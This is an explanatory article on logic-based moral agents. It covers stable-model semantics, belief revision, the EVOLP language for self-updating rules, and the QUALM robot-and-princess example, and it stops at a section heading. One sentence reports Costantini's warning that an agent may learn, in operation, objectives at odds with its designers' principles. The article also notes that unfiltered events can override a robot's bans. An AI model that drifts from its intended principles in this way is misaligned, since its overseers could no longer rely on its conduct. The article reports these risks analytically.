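# How Logic-Based Agents Revise Their Own Ethical Knowledge

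## What does a logic-based moral agent store, and what can change it?

A logic-based moral agent is a computer program that keeps its ethical knowledge as explicit sentences and rules, and reasons from them to decide what it may do. It has two parts. The knowledge base stores facts about the situation, rules, norms, and priorities among the norms. The reasoner is a general procedure that computes what follows from whatever the knowledge base contains. Such agents belong to machine ethics, whose researchers want both to equip machines for moral decisions in particular jobs and to understand moral theories better by making them precise enough to run.

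A neural network, by contrast, holds what it has learned about right and wrong in the numerical weights of its connections. In *Towards Modeling Morality Computationally with Logic Programming*, Saptawijaya and Pereira describe a network from earlier work that learned from cases of killing and of allowing to die and then classified new cases. Such a network contains no readable rule against killing, and changing its judgments usually means training it again. In a logic-based agent, a person can read the rule, delete it or attach an exception. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, counts this as the main advantage of the approach, because each conclusion has a proof that translates fairly easily into an explanation in ordinary language.

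The most widely used AI systems today are language models, which are neural networks. Logic-based moral agents are mostly research prototypes. Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, call their system a proof of concept and test it on classic dilemmas from philosophy.

### Facts, rules and what follows from them

Many of these agents store their knowledge as a logic program, a set of rules of the form "head if body". A rule with no body is a fact. Take a care robot that looks after a resident in a home and meets a visitor at the door:

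```
relative.
tell ← relative.
```

The first line records that the visitor is a relative. The second is a norm that permits the robot to tell a relative about the resident's health. The reasoner starts from the facts and adds the head of every rule whose body it already has, until it can add nothing new. Here it starts with `relative`, adds `tell`, and stops.

Now the resident objects, and a nurse adds the fact `objects.` to the store. Nothing happens. The robot can still derive `tell`, because in a program without negation a new fact can add conclusions but never remove one. To make the objection count, the norm needs an exception:

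```
relative.
tell ← relative, not objects.
```

The word `not` stands for default negation, so `not objects` holds when the reasoner cannot derive `objects`. The robot may tell until the nurse adds `objects.`, and then it loses that permission even though the rule hasn't changed. Logicians call this reasoning nonmonotonic because adding statements to the store can remove conclusions as well as produce new ones.

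Default negation is hard to evaluate because, to establish `not objects`, the reasoner has to know everything that is derivable, which may itself depend on other negations. Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, solved this in 1988 by guessing an answer and checking it. Their method starts with a guessed set M of atoms (simple statements such as `tell`) that might be exactly the true ones. It removes every rule whose body contains `not A` for some A in M, then deletes the negated conditions from the remaining rules. The result, called the reduct, has no negation, so it has exactly one smallest set of consequences. If that set is M, then M is a stable model, meaning that the program's own rules support everything in it.

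For the care robot after the objection, one possible guess is {relative, objects, tell}. Because this guess contains `objects`, the norm is removed and the reduct yields only {relative, objects}, so the guess fails. The guess {relative, objects} also removes the norm, but now the consequences match the guess. It is therefore the stable model, and it contains no permission to tell.

A program can have several stable models, or none. Gelfond and Lifschitz point out that the single rule `p ← not p` has none. If p is left out of the model, the rule derives it, and if p is included, no rule supports it. The following program has two stable models.

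```
relative.
tell ← relative, not silent.
silent ← relative, not tell.
```

The robot tells in one model and keeps silent in the other. With several models, the reasoner needs a policy of accepting either only what holds in every model (cautious reasoning) or whatever holds in at least one (brave reasoning). Cautious reasoning gives neither `tell` nor `silent` here, so the robot has no decision while the visitor waits. Saptawijaya and Pereira instead use such loops to generate candidate decisions, with one model for each course of action.

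An integrity constraint, a rule with an empty head, removes unacceptable models. The constraint `← tell, objects.` discards every model in which the robot tells although the resident has objected. Adding it to the two-model program together with the fact `objects.` leaves only the model in which the robot stays silent. In their treatment of the trolley problem, where an agent can save five people but one other person will die, Saptawijaya and Pereira use a constraint of this form to eliminate any decision that involves intentional killing. A constraint can only remove models, so if the program has no acceptable model, the reasoner is left without an answer.

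Default negation, written `not`, means that the store gives no grounds for a statement, while strong negation, written ¬, means that the store establishes that the statement is false. Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner (2009), in their tutorial *Answer Set Programming*, explain the difference with John McCarthy's example of an agent at a railway crossing. If its rule is "walk if not train", the agent walks whenever it has no record of a train, including when it has failed to notice one. If its rule is "walk if ¬train", it walks only when it can prove that no train is coming. The same choice affects the care robot's policy on medical privacy. Under `tell ← relative, not objects`, the robot discloses until the resident objects, and under `tell ← relative, ¬objects`, it waits until someone has recorded that she does not mind.

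### Four kinds of content

An update can alter several kinds of thing, and it is easy to run them together because they all sit in the same store as lines of the same shape. Suppose the visitor is the resident's stepson, and the home prefers to write the objection as a norm in its own right:

```
stepson.
relative ← stepson.
tell ← relative.
¬tell ← objects.
```

The store also contains a priority rule that the prohibition takes precedence when the last two norms conflict. Nobody has objected so far, so the robot may tell the stepson.

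The simplest way to reverse that verdict is to change a fact. If the resident objects, both norms apply and the prohibition prevails. Saptawijaya and Pereira give a more elaborate case. On a foggy day, an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track where one man is standing, to save five people on the main track. According to its store, the side track is straight, so the five would be safe whether or not the trolley hit the man, and his death is a side effect. The doctrine of double effect tolerates harm as a side effect of doing good but never as the means to it, so it permits the diversion. When the fog lifts, the fact `foggy` no longer holds, and a rule in the store now implies that the side track loops back towards the five, so that only the man's body stops the trolley. His death is now the means of saving them, so the agent's unchanged doctrine forbids the diversion.

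`relative ← stepson` is a classifying rule. It defines what falls under a word that the norms use, without itself permitting or forbidding anything. King, Dignum and Jonker, in *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?*, use the philosopher John Searle's formula for such rules, "A counts-as B in context C". If the home decides that only blood relations and spouses count as relatives, this line is removed and the store no longer supports `tell`, even though the wording of the disclosure norm hasn't changed. A robot that acts only on explicit permissions will then keep quiet.

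Changing a classifying rule can have wide effects. Legal theorists call classifying rules constitutive, and rules that demand, forbid or permit something regulative. Maranhão, Casini and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Change*, give the example of software, which an international treaty defined as literary work. That definition brought source code under the existing copyright rules, along with authors' "moral rights", such as the right to regret a work and withdraw it from distribution. Several jurisdictions then had to remove these rights for software. According to the paper, lawmakers seldom see such effects at once or in full.

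The home can also change the norms without changing the facts or definitions. It might adopt the rule `¬tell ← relative, not consent`, which forbids telling even relatives anything until the resident has agreed, and rank it above the old permission. With no consent on record, the home would then refuse to tell the stepson.

Finally, the agent stores priorities, which matter only when norms conflict. After the resident objects, the robot must keep quiet. If the ranking were swapped so that the family's claim to information came first, the robot would again be allowed to tell the stepson, even though every fact, definition and norm stayed the same. If the home stored no priority at all, the program would derive both `tell` and `¬tell`. Eiter and colleagues explain that this kind of contradiction leaves the program with no models, so the robot would lose all its conclusions, including those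 about mealtimes and medication.

Law has long had standard priorities for conflicts between rules: a rule from a higher authority beats one from a lower authority, a later rule beats an earlier one, and a more specific rule beats a more general one. The first priority takes precedence over the other two, which can conflict with each other. Maranhão and colleagues imagine a new statute that lets private road operators exploit the margins of a road commercially, and an older one that lets electricity companies use those margins for their lines. If the operator wants to charge the electricity company a fee, the later rule favours the operator and the more specific one arguably favours the company, though lawyers could dispute which rule is more specific.

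### Where changes come from

The resident's objection, the lifting of the fog and a new rule from the home's management are external updates because they reach the robot from outside. An internal update comes from the agent's own rules or its examination of itself. Saptawijaya and Pereira mention both kinds, noting that an agent may learn something from the world or update itself of its own accord in pursuit of a goal.

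Costantini describes one way the internal kind of change can work. A designer specifies a property that should hold over some period and a countermeasure in case it fails. While running, the agent pauses its current activity, checks the property against its record of events, and modifies its own state if necessary. Suppose the care robot checks that no one else overhears conversations about a resident's health, and its log shows that on Tuesday it spoke to the stepson in the full dining room. The countermeasure adds `¬tell ← dining_room` to the store, with a high priority. This change is internal because the robot's own check produced it. The line between the two kinds is not perfectly sharp, though, since the robot's log consists of past observations. Evolving logic programs, a language for self-updating programs, go further and allow a rule whose conclusion is an instruction to add another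 rule.

### What is stored and what merely follows

An agent is committed not only to the sentences in its store but also to whatever follows from them, and theorists of belief change distinguish the two. A belief base contains only the stored sentences, while a belief set contains everything that follows from what the agent believes, which is always infinitely more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* gives the example of someone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*. That person's belief set also contains "either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*", a sentence nobody would hold for its own sake.

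The distinction matters because two agents can agree on everything today and disagree after the same correction. The encyclopedia illustrates this with two observers of a parliamentary vote, and the example adapts easily to care robots. Suppose one robot has stored two separate sentences, "Tom is a relative" and "the robot may tell Tom". A second has stored "Tom is a relative" and "the robot may tell Tom if, and only if, he is a relative". Their belief sets are identical. Then reception reports that Tom is not a relative after all. The first robot gives up the sentence about kinship but keeps the permission, which it had stored separately. The second gives up the same sentence and now concludes that it may not tell Tom. Predicting how an agent will respond to new information therefore requires looking at what it stores, not just at its present verdicts.

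It would seem harmless, at least, for an agent to store a conclusion it has already drawn. In classical logic this leaves its present beliefs as they were. In a logic program it may not, as Eiter and colleagues show with four rules:

```
b ← not c.
c ← not b.
a ← not a.
a ← b.
```

The first two rules allow either b or c. The third rule eliminates any model in which nothing else supports a. Only b supports a, so b must hold, and the only stable model is {a, b}. Adding a to the program as a fact, since it was true anyway, makes the third rule ineffective, so {a, c} becomes a second stable model. A cautious reasoner can then no longer conclude b. This problem arises only when atoms depend on negation in a circle, but programmers use that same structure to represent open decisions.

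### Two problems

Any agent that changes its own store has to keep it consistent. Detecting a contradiction can be hard, since deciding whether a variable-free program has any stable model is NP-complete. No known method is fast in every case, although practical solvers cope with large programs. Repairing a contradiction is harder to specify, because there is often more than one way to do it. Maranhão and colleagues take a regulation with two rules, that Brasilia is the capital of Brazil and that the federal administration must sit in the capital. A new rule then places the administration in Rio de Janeiro. This conflicts with the two old rules together, but with neither alone. Lawmakers could keep the first old rule, keep the second, or drop both, and logic alone does not determine which. Starting the repair from a belief base matters because everything follows from a contradiction in classical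 logic. The only inconsistent belief set therefore contains every sentence of the language, and nothing in it indicates what to save.

The other problem is deciding which changes to accept. AGM, the best-known theory of belief revision, assumes that the new sentence is accepted and that old ones are dropped where necessary to keep the beliefs consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes variants that weigh the new sentence against existing beliefs or protect a core of beliefs from any revision. A care robot needs some such way to screen changes. If the stepson says the resident has changed her mind, the robot has to decide whether his word counts as a withdrawal of her objection. Institutions handle this with rules about rule changes. In an example from King and colleagues, a majority vote counts as a change of the rules. Internal updates need the same scrutiny, since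 Costantini warns that an agent may learn things in operation that lead it to objectives at odds with the principles its designers meant to give it. A consistency check will not detect this, because even a store whose only norm is that the robot may tell anyone anything contains no contradiction.

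## How can a logic program add to and override its own rules?

When a nurse edits the care robot's store by hand, she chooses which rules to add and which to remove. A program that updates itself needs a way to derive that a new rule belongs in the store, and a way to determine which rule prevails when the new one conflicts with an old one. *Evolving Logic Programs* (Alferes, Brogi and colleagues, 2002) introduced a language called EVOLP that handles both with one reserved word, `assert`, and the convention that newer rules override older ones.

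### Setting an old rule aside

Suppose the home's norm is `tell ← relative`, and the management now wants to stop disclosure wherever a resident has blocked it. Adding the new rule produces a contradiction as soon as a relative asks about such a resident. Deleting the old rule goes too far, because most residents have blocked nothing. *A Brief History of Updates of Answer-Set Programs* (Leite and Slota, 2022) describes the same difficulty in law. One regulation lets institutions sign contracts below a certain value without a public offer, and a later one denies this to publicly funded foundations that have not filed last year's tax return. The earlier regulation should stop applying to those foundations but still apply to everyone else.

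An early proposal, published by Alferes and Pereira in 1996, updated a program's conclusions instead of its rules. Leite and Slota illustrate its flaw with an agent whose rules send it to a restaurant if it has money and home if it has none. The agent has money until a thief robs it, and a new rule states that a robbed agent has no money. The proposal changes as few of the agent's existing conclusions as possible to fit the new information. It therefore concludes that the agent has no money but still plans to eat at the restaurant, even though having money was the only justification for that plan. In 1998, Leite and Pereira compared this mistake to a misreading of Newton's law of inertia. A body may be at rest because several forces cancel out, and it starts to move when one of them is removed. Similarly, a conclusion should persist only while some rule still supports it.

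Later approaches therefore keep the rules in order of arrival and recompute the conclusions after every change. Many settle conflicts by causal rejection, which sets aside an older rule only where a newer applicable rule directly contradicts it. Two rules directly contradict each other when, for example, one has the head `tell` and the other `not tell`. The older rule stays in the store and takes effect again once the newer one no longer applies. Researchers disagree about whether a rule that has been set aside can still set aside others. Eiter, Fink and colleagues rule this out in *On Properties of Update Sequences Based on Causal Rejection*, while EVOLP allows it.

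Ordinary logic programs permit `not` only in the body of a rule, but EVOLP has to permit it in the head too. Leite and Slota use a version of the railway crossing to show why strong negation would not be enough. In this version, the agent stops to listen when it has no evidence either way. After a train has passed, an update with `¬train` would send the agent across the tracks, possibly in front of the next train. An update with `not train` only cancels the old evidence, so the agent listens. Similarly, `not tell` removes the robot's permission without establishing anything else.

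### The definitions

A dynamic logic program is a sequence P1 ⊕ P2 ⊕ ... ⊕ Pn, in which each program contains rules newer than those before it. To find its stable models at step s, the reasoner again guesses a set M of true atoms and checks the guess. It uses two auxiliary sets:

```
Rejects(M)  = { L ← Body in Pi :  some rule  not L ← Body'  in Pj,
                                  with i < j ≤ s, has Body' true in M }

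Defaults(M) = { not A :  no rule  A ← Body  in P1, ..., Ps
                         has Body true in M }
```

Rejects(M) contains every rule that a later rule contradicts, provided the later rule's conditions hold in M. (If L is already `not tell`, then `not L` is `tell`, so a new permission can override an old ban as well.) Defaults(M) contains the negation of every atom for which the whole sequence offers no applicable rule. M is a stable model at step s if

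```
M ∪ { not A : A is not in M }
      =  least( [ (P1 ∪ ... ∪ Ps) − Rejects(M) ]  ∪  Defaults(M) )
```

where `least` treats each `not A` as though it were an ordinary atom and collects everything that the remaining rules yield.

In this example, the older program is P1 = {`relative.`, `tell ← relative.`}, the newer one is P2 = {`blocked.`, `not tell ← blocked.`}, and the guess is M = {relative, blocked}. The rule `not tell ← blocked` applies and overrides the older `tell ← relative`, which goes into Rejects(M). Defaults(M) is empty because each of the three atoms has a rule whose body is true. The remaining rules yield `relative`, `blocked` and `not tell`, which matches the guess. If M had also included `tell`, the check would have failed, because the only rule supporting `tell` is rejected.

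Defaults(M) also takes rejected rules into account. While the store holds an applicable rule for `tell`, however old, the reasoner cannot assume `not tell` by default and has to derive it from a newer rule. An earlier version of the semantics lacked this restriction, and Leite and Slota show that the empty update `not p ← not p` could produce a model in which the fact `p` no longer held. The restriction fixes this, though some other updates that ought to change nothing still have an effect.

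### Rules that add rules

If R is a rule, then `assert(R)` is an atom. It can stand in the head or the body of another rule, and R may itself contain further assertions, to any depth. Whenever `assert(R)` is true at one step, R belongs to the program added at the next. If I1, I2, ... are the sets of atoms true at successive steps and P is the initial program, then

```
P1 = P
Pi = { R : assert(R) is in I(i−1) }     for i ≥ 2
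```

The sequence ⟨I1, ..., In⟩ is an evolution stable model if every Ii is a stable model of P1 ⊕ ... ⊕ Pi at step i. It describes one way the program could develop over n steps.

This is enough for internal updates. The robot that noticed it had discussed a resident's health in the full dining room could carry the countermeasure as an ordinary rule:

```
assert(not tell ← dining_room) ← overheard.
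```

At the step where the log check yields `overheard`, the assertion becomes true, and the ban is in the store from the next step onwards. A rule such as `alert_nurse ← assert(not tell ← dining_room)` would call a nurse one step before the ban takes effect, because an assertion in a rule's body lets the program react to a change before it happens.

Alferes and colleagues give a small program that changes itself without any input:

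```
a.
assert(b ← a) ← not c.
assert(not a) ← b.
c ← assert(not a).
```

At step 1, `a` is true and `c` is not, so the program asserts `b ← a`. At step 2, this rule makes `b` true, so the program asserts `not a`, and this assertion makes `c` true. At step 3, the new `not a` overrides the original fact `a`. The rule `b ← a` is still stored but no longer applies, and `a`, `b` and `c` are all false.

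EVOLP has no command for deleting a rule, since programmers can get the same effect by adding rules with negated heads. The store therefore keeps its whole history. *Reactive Multi-Context Systems* (2016) presents a framework for combining knowledge bases written in different logics. Its `next` operator works much like `assert`, and the framework can reproduce EVOLP's evolutions.

### Observations and instructions

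So far the program develops in isolation. To let the outside world in, EVOLP adds a sequence of events E1, E2, ..., each of them a set of rules that arrives at one particular step. The condition on the models becomes that Ii must be a stable model at step i of

```
P1 ⊕ P2 ⊕ ... ⊕ (Pi ∪ Ei)
```

The event Ei counts only at step i, so an observation such as `blocked` is true just when the robot makes it. An instruction, written `assert(R)`, also lasts one step, but it adds R to the next program, where R stays. The `assert` wrapper is all that distinguishes a lasting instruction from a passing observation, so if a programmer leaves it out, the robot keeps the instruction for only one step.

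Let the robot start with the following program:

```
relative.
tell ← relative.
```

At step 1 the management proposes a ban that will need approval, by sending the event

```
assert(assert(not tell ← blocked) ← approve).
```

At step 2, the approval arrives and the robot observes that the resident has blocked disclosure. The robot makes the same observation at step 3, and nothing arrives at step 4.

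| Step | Event | Rule newly in the store | `tell` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the proposal | the initial program | true |
| 2 | `approve`, `blocked` | `assert(not tell ← blocked) ← approve` | true |
| 3 | `blocked` | `not tell ← blocked` | false |
| 4 | none | none | true |

At step 2 the resident has already blocked disclosure, but the store contains only a rule for adopting the ban, so `tell` remains true. The approval triggers that rule, and the ban is in the store at step 3. It defeats the permission because it is newer and its condition holds. At step 4 the ban is still in the store, but nobody has repeated the observation `blocked`. The reasoner finds no rule for `blocked` and takes it to be false, so the old permission applies again. The robot would now tell the relative about the resident's health, even though the resident has not changed her mind.

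The remedy is to turn her objection into a stored fact. Alferes and colleagues do this in their main example, a program that controls a lift. With the rule `request(F) ← push(F)`, the lift would remember a passenger's request only while the button was being pressed. They write `assert(request(F)) ← push(F)` instead, and the request stays in the store until the lift has reached floor F and opened its door. The care robot can use the same pattern, with one name for the act of objecting and another for the state that it leaves behind:

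```
assert(blocked) ← objects.
assert(not blocked) ← withdraws.
```

If the robot has these two rules from the start and step 2 brings `approve` and `objects`, both the ban and the fact `blocked` are in the store from step 3. `tell` is false from step 3 until one step after the resident withdraws her objection, when the newer `not blocked` defeats the older `blocked` and the permission returns.

The separate names are necessary. With a single name, the rule `assert(blocked) ← blocked` would make the first observation last, but it would also assert `blocked` again at every step, including the one at which the resident withdraws. The next program would then contain both `blocked` and `not blocked`, neither older than the other, and it would have no model.

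The repaired program still reacts one step late. When the resident objects, `blocked` is not yet in the store and the robot may still tell. But an event can contain rules as well as facts, so the nurse's terminal could send `not tell` together with `objects`. The rule `not tell` suspends the permission at once, and the fact `objects` keeps it suspended from the next step on.

### Nested assertions as an approval procedure

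The proposal at step 1 contained one assertion inside another, so that the ban had to wait for approval. Alferes and colleagues use three levels to model legislation. In their example a bill becomes law only after parliament has voted for it and the president has then approved it. The bill, which they call r1, punishes abortion with prison:

```
assert(assert(assert(jail(X) ← abort(X)) ← a(r1)) ← v(r1)).
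```

Here `v(r1)` is the vote and `a(r1)` is the president's approval. Once the bill arrives, the store contains a rule triggered by the vote. The vote adds a rule triggered by the approval, and the approval adds the law. An approval that comes before the vote, or at the same step, has no effect because the rule it would trigger is not yet in the store. If the bill arrives at step 1, the law can be in force no earlier than step 4.

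A second bill, r2, then exempts women whose lives are in danger, with the rule `not jail(X) ← abort(X), danger(X)`. Until r2 has passed both stages, Lisa, whose life was in danger, goes to prison under the first law. Afterwards she does not, because the newer rule applies to her and overrides the older one. Mary was in no danger, so the first law still applies to her.

Each approval names its bill, which avoids two problems with the bare `approve` in the care robot's trace. If two proposals had been waiting, a single `approve` would have adopted both. The rule that waits for approval also remains in the store after it has been used, so a later `approve` meant for something else would assert the old ban again. The ban would then be the newest rule and could override exceptions that the home had added in the meantime.

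EVOLP does not require anyone to submit a rule as a proposal, and its definitions do not include a sender for an event. If the stepson's words reached the robot as the event `assert(tell)`, the fact `tell` would enter the store at the next step and override the ban. A stored rule `not assert(tell)` would not prevent this, because causal rejection favours the newer event. The programmer could add a constraint that leaves the program without any model when such an event arrives, but this would stop the robot's reasoning altogether. Alferes and colleagues leave the filtering of incoming perceptions and requests to the surrounding agent architecture, which they do not specify.

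### Several futures, or none

A program with several stable models at one step can develop in several ways from there, because each model may assert different rules. Alferes and colleagues use this to represent incomplete knowledge. In their lift example, the controller receives a signal that may or may not mean that the lift has reached the next floor. They replace the fact `floor` with two rules:

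```
floor ← not no_signal.
no_signal ← not floor.
```

From that step on, there are two evolutions. An atom counts as true after n steps if every stable model after n steps contains it, as false if none does, and as unknown otherwise. One step after the doubtful signal, it is true that the lift is heading for the third floor, but it is unknown whether the lift is at the third or fourth floor and whether its door is open.

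The care robot could treat a mumbled remark in the same way, with `objects ← not misheard` and `misheard ← not objects`. One evolution then records the objection and the other does not, so once the ban is in force, `tell` is unknown at the next step. A robot that discloses only when `tell` is true would not disclose anything. The drawback is that each such remark can double the number of evolutions. After ten remarks there could be 1,024, each with its own store, and a new instruction may have different effects in each.

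Conflicting rules can also leave a program with no evolution. Suppose two managers send instructions at the same step, one asserting `tell ← relative` and the other `not tell ← relative`. At the next step both rules are equally new. Rejects(M) requires the winning rule to be strictly later, so neither defeats the other, the reasoner derives both `tell` and `not tell`, and no guess passes the check. Alferes and colleagues call such a program inconsistent after n steps, and they point out that it has no models at any later step either. Later corrections can't help, because every longer evolution would have to include the step that has no model. Their definition of truth also stops being informative, because when there are no models, every atom is trivially in all of them and in none of them, and so counts as both true and false.

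When only some evolutions end in a contradiction, the problem is harder to notice. Suppose a badly written rule causes a contradiction only in the evolution where the resident objected. That evolution disappears and the one in which the robot misheard her remains, so `tell` changes from unknown to true. The programming error has made the robot certain that it may tell.

The paper leaves to future work how a program could continue after a contradiction. It mentions three possible approaches: removing the rules that clash, using a paraconsistent logic (one in which a contradiction does not imply everything), and applying some form of belief revision.

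### Languages with update commands

EVOLP grew out of dissatisfaction with languages that had a separate command for each kind of update. Alferes, Pereira and colleagues (2002), in *LUPS*, had designed one of these because most research on logic programming dealt with knowledge that does not change over time. LUPS has commands such as `assert`, `retract`, `always` and `cancel`, each with a rule as its argument and an optional condition after the word `when`. The command

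```
always (not tell ← blocked) when approve
```

adds the ban at every later step where `approve` is true. In EVOLP this is the rule `assert(not tell ← blocked) ← approve`. Eiter, Fink and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework for Declarative Update Specifications in Logic Programs*, presented EPI, which extends LUPS so that one command can depend on whether another is being carried out and outside events can influence the updates.

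The argument for EVOLP is that no fixed list of commands covers every case. LUPS, for example, cannot directly express that one condition should create a rule that takes effect only when a second condition holds, as the approval procedure requires. In EVOLP the standing instructions are rules, so later rules can override them. When the buttons of the ageing lift begin to stick, an event can assert `not assert(request(F)) ← stuck(F)`, after which pressing a stuck button does not record a request.

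EVOLP's smaller vocabulary makes some simple tasks laborious. LUPS, for example, has a command for a rule that should hold for only one step. In EVOLP, the programmer has to add a switch to the rule's conditions, assert the rule and the switch together, and write another rule that turns the switch off at the next step unless something asserts it again.

The languages also treat uncertainty differently. LUPS and EPI do not branch. According to Alferes and colleagues, LUPS evaluates its conditions against the union of all stable models, while EPI and a later version of LUPS use their intersection. In the case of the mumbled remark, `objects` is true in one of the two models, so it belongs to the union but not to the intersection. With the union, the robot would record an objection that the resident may not have made, and with the intersection it would ignore one that she may have made. EVOLP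 keeps both possibilities, so someone must still decide how the robot should act when it does not know whether she objected.

### The cost of reasoning about an evolving store

Eiter, Fink and colleagues report in *Reasoning about Evolving Nonmonotonic Knowledge Bases* that, for programs without variables, deciding whether something holds after a given series of updates is coNP-complete under several update semantics, including the one that EVOLP uses. A single program without updates has the same complexity, so in the worst case the updates add little difficulty. Causal rejection does not try to set aside as few rules as possible. When Eiter and colleagues added this requirement to their own update semantics, the complexity rose by one level in the polynomial hierarchy, the standard scale of problems at and beyond NP.

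The other kind of question concerns every possible future. The home's management might want a guarantee that the robot will never tell while a block is in place, whatever events arrive. Eiter and colleagues devised a temporal logic for such questions, in which this guarantee is written `AG(blocked ⊃ ∼tell)`, where `AG` means "in every future, at every step". The original care robot fails this test at step 2 of its trace, where `blocked` and `tell` are both true. One of their own examples, an agent that searches online shops for a product, passes a similar test, which requires the agent to query some site whenever a shop is online and has a sale.

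In general, no algorithm can answer these questions. The procedure that turns events into updates can simulate any computer program, so an algorithm that always answered them would also solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. Restrictions make the problem decidable, with worst-case memory ranging from polynomial to doubly exponential in the size of the problem. The polynomial case requires, among other things, that each update depend only on the agent's current beliefs and a limited number of recent events, and that all rules that could enter the store come from a fixed and fairly small set. Eiter and colleagues show that EPI without variables needs only polynomial memory, though polynomial memory can still mean exponential running time.

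They proved these results for a general model that covers LUPS and EPI, not for EVOLP itself. Still, the condition about a fixed stock of rules suggests a way to keep an EVOLP agent manageable, because a program can only add rules that already appear inside one of its assertions or inside an event. A home that limits the rules outsiders may send therefore also limits what the robot's store could ever contain. EVOLP/R, a simplified version described in *Joint Tabling of Logic Program Abductions and Updates* (2014), goes further by restricting updates to fluents, which are facts whose truth can change over time.

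## How has rule updating been applied to moral rules?

Saptawijaya and Pereira have used updating to let an agent switch moral rules in the middle of a story. Their system, QUALM, combines a simplified version of EVOLP, which Pereira helped design, with abduction and counterfactual reasoning. Abduction is the search for hypotheses or actions that would make a goal true. Counterfactual reasoning means working out what would have happened if a past event had gone differently. QUALM runs in XSB Prolog, a logic programming system that can store and reuse the answers to earlier queries.

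### Rules with switches

EVOLP/R, the version of EVOLP inside QUALM, can change only fluents, so it reaches rules indirectly. Every rule has a name, which is itself a fluent and appears among the rule's conditions. As Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *Program Updating by Incremental and Answer Subsumption Tabling*, explain, asserting the name turns the rule on, and asserting the name's complement turns it off. The complement of a fluent F, written ∼F, is its explicit opposite. The care robot might have these two rules:

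```
tell  ← #rule(family), relative.
∼tell ← #rule(ban), blocked.
```

The home adopts the ban by asserting `#rule(ban)` and suspends it by asserting `∼#rule(ban)`. Saptawijaya and Pereira note that the programmer must know all the rules beforehand, which excludes any that the agent constructs, learns or receives from outside. Updating a moral rule in QUALM therefore means activating or suspending a rule that the programmer has already written.

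EVOLP/R also keeps an observation until a newer update contradicts it, rather than for a single step as in EVOLP, so the robot has to receive `blocked` only once. For a momentary event, such as a ring at the door, the programmer adds `assert(∼ring) ← ring`, which cancels the observation one step later.

To settle conflicts, EVOLP/R records when each fluent last became true. A conclusion takes the latest time among its conditions, and F holds if its time is no earlier than that of ∼F. Suppose both of the robot's rules are active from step 1, a relative arrives at step 2, and the resident blocks disclosure at step 3. Then `tell` has time 2 and `∼tell` has time 3, so the robot keeps quiet. If the last two events happen in the opposite order, `tell` has the later time and the robot may talk. EVOLP decides such a conflict by the age of the rules, but in EVOLP/R a visitor's arrival can override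 an objection that still stands. A careful programmer would prevent this by adding `not blocked` to the permission's conditions.

If the relative's arrival and the objection reach the robot at the same step, `tell` and `∼tell` both hold. EVOLP would then have no model, whereas EVOLP/R keeps working and the rest of the store remains usable. The designer has to resolve the conflict, for instance with an integrity constraint or a preference. If the designer forgets, the robot has both a permission and a prohibition, with no way to choose between them.

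### The robot and the princess

Gonçalo Lopes and Pereira first programmed the story in 2010, on an older system called ACORDA. A robot has to rescue a princess from a castle and must defeat one of two guards, a giant spider or a human ninja. Saptawijaya and Pereira rebuilt it in QUALM to demonstrate what they call moral updating, in which an agent adopts new and possibly overriding moral rules on top of those it already follows. With shortened names and the switches written out, the robot's program is:

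```
guard(spider).   value(spider, 0.4).
guard(ninja).    value(ninja, 0.7).
human(ninja).
survives(G) ← value(G, V), V > 0.6.
rescue ← #rule(utilitarian), guard(G), fight(G), survives(G).
rescue ← #rule(knight), guard(G), fight(G).
```

The values represent the robot's prospects against each guard, and it survives a fight only if the value is above 0.6. The rule named "utilitarian" allows a rescue only if the robot will survive it, so despite its name, the rule takes only the robot's welfare into account. The "knight" rule requires a rescue whether or not the robot will survive. `fight(G)` is an abducible, a statement that the reasoner may assume to reach its goal, so when the robot queries `rescue`, the answer is a guard to fight.

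At the start of the story, both names are switched off, so neither rule for `rescue` can apply. The query fails, and the princess stays in the castle. The programmer chose this initial setting, and it has not yet been changed from inside or outside.

In the next plot, the robot switches on `#rule(utilitarian)` to improve its chances of surviving. The spider's 0.4 is below the threshold and the ninja's 0.7 is above it, so QUALM returns `fight(ninja)`. Saptawijaya and Pereira describe the switch as the robot updating itself, which makes it an internal update. But the simplified program in their chapter has no `assert` rule to trigger the switch. A fully internal change would need one, with a condition stating when the robot should start to take its survival into account.

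The princess then objects that the robot should not kill a human. She follows a "Gandhi" rule, which her own program satisfies by abducing `not fight(ninja)`, and she imposes this result on the robot. This external influence does not alter the robot's knowledge base. The result is added to the query's input context, a list of assumptions that any answer must be consistent with. QUALM still has `fight(ninja)` in a table from the previous plot, but discards it because it conflicts with the context. Fighting the spider still fails the survival test, so no solution remains, and in the visual version of the story the robot abandons its mission.

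The ban is part of the query's context, so it lasts only as long as someone keeps supplying it. If the robot queried `rescue` again with an empty context, it would go back to fighting the ninja. The ban also omits the princess's reason. Her rule concerns human guards, but the robot receives only an instruction about this ninja, so if a human archer with a value of 0.8 joined the guards, the robot would be free to fight him. QUALM can store such a prohibition as an expectation. In *Joint Tabling of Logic Program Abductions and Updates*, the reasoner may assume an action only if the store holds an expectation for it and none against it, and updates can change both kinds of expectation. An update with `expect_not(fight(ninja))` would therefore make the ban part of the robot's own knowledge. To cover every human guard, the programmer would have to prepare a general rule.

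In the last plot, the princess insists on being saved and switches on `#rule(knight)`. This is fully an external update because it changes the robot's store. Her ban on fighting the ninja is still in the context, so the only remaining solution is `fight(spider)`. The robot fights the spider and does not survive, because 0.4 is not above the required 0.6.

The knight rule has the same head as the utilitarian rule, so the two never contradict each other, and the robot can have both switched on without either overriding the other. But the knight rule has weaker conditions, so any guard who satisfies the utilitarian rule also satisfies the knight rule. Once the knight rule is on, the survival threshold no longer restricts the robot's choice.

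Saptawijaya and Pereira connect the exchange to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which judges an action by whether the principle behind it can be justified to others, and allows justified exceptions. The robot can defend fighting the ninja by citing its utilitarian rule, and the princess can answer with an exception. Saptawijaya and Pereira concede that this is an argument only in an informal sense. The program does not weigh her reasons against the robot's. Whatever she imposes takes effect, even an order that destroys the robot, and the robot has no rule that would let it refuse.

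### The foggy trolley

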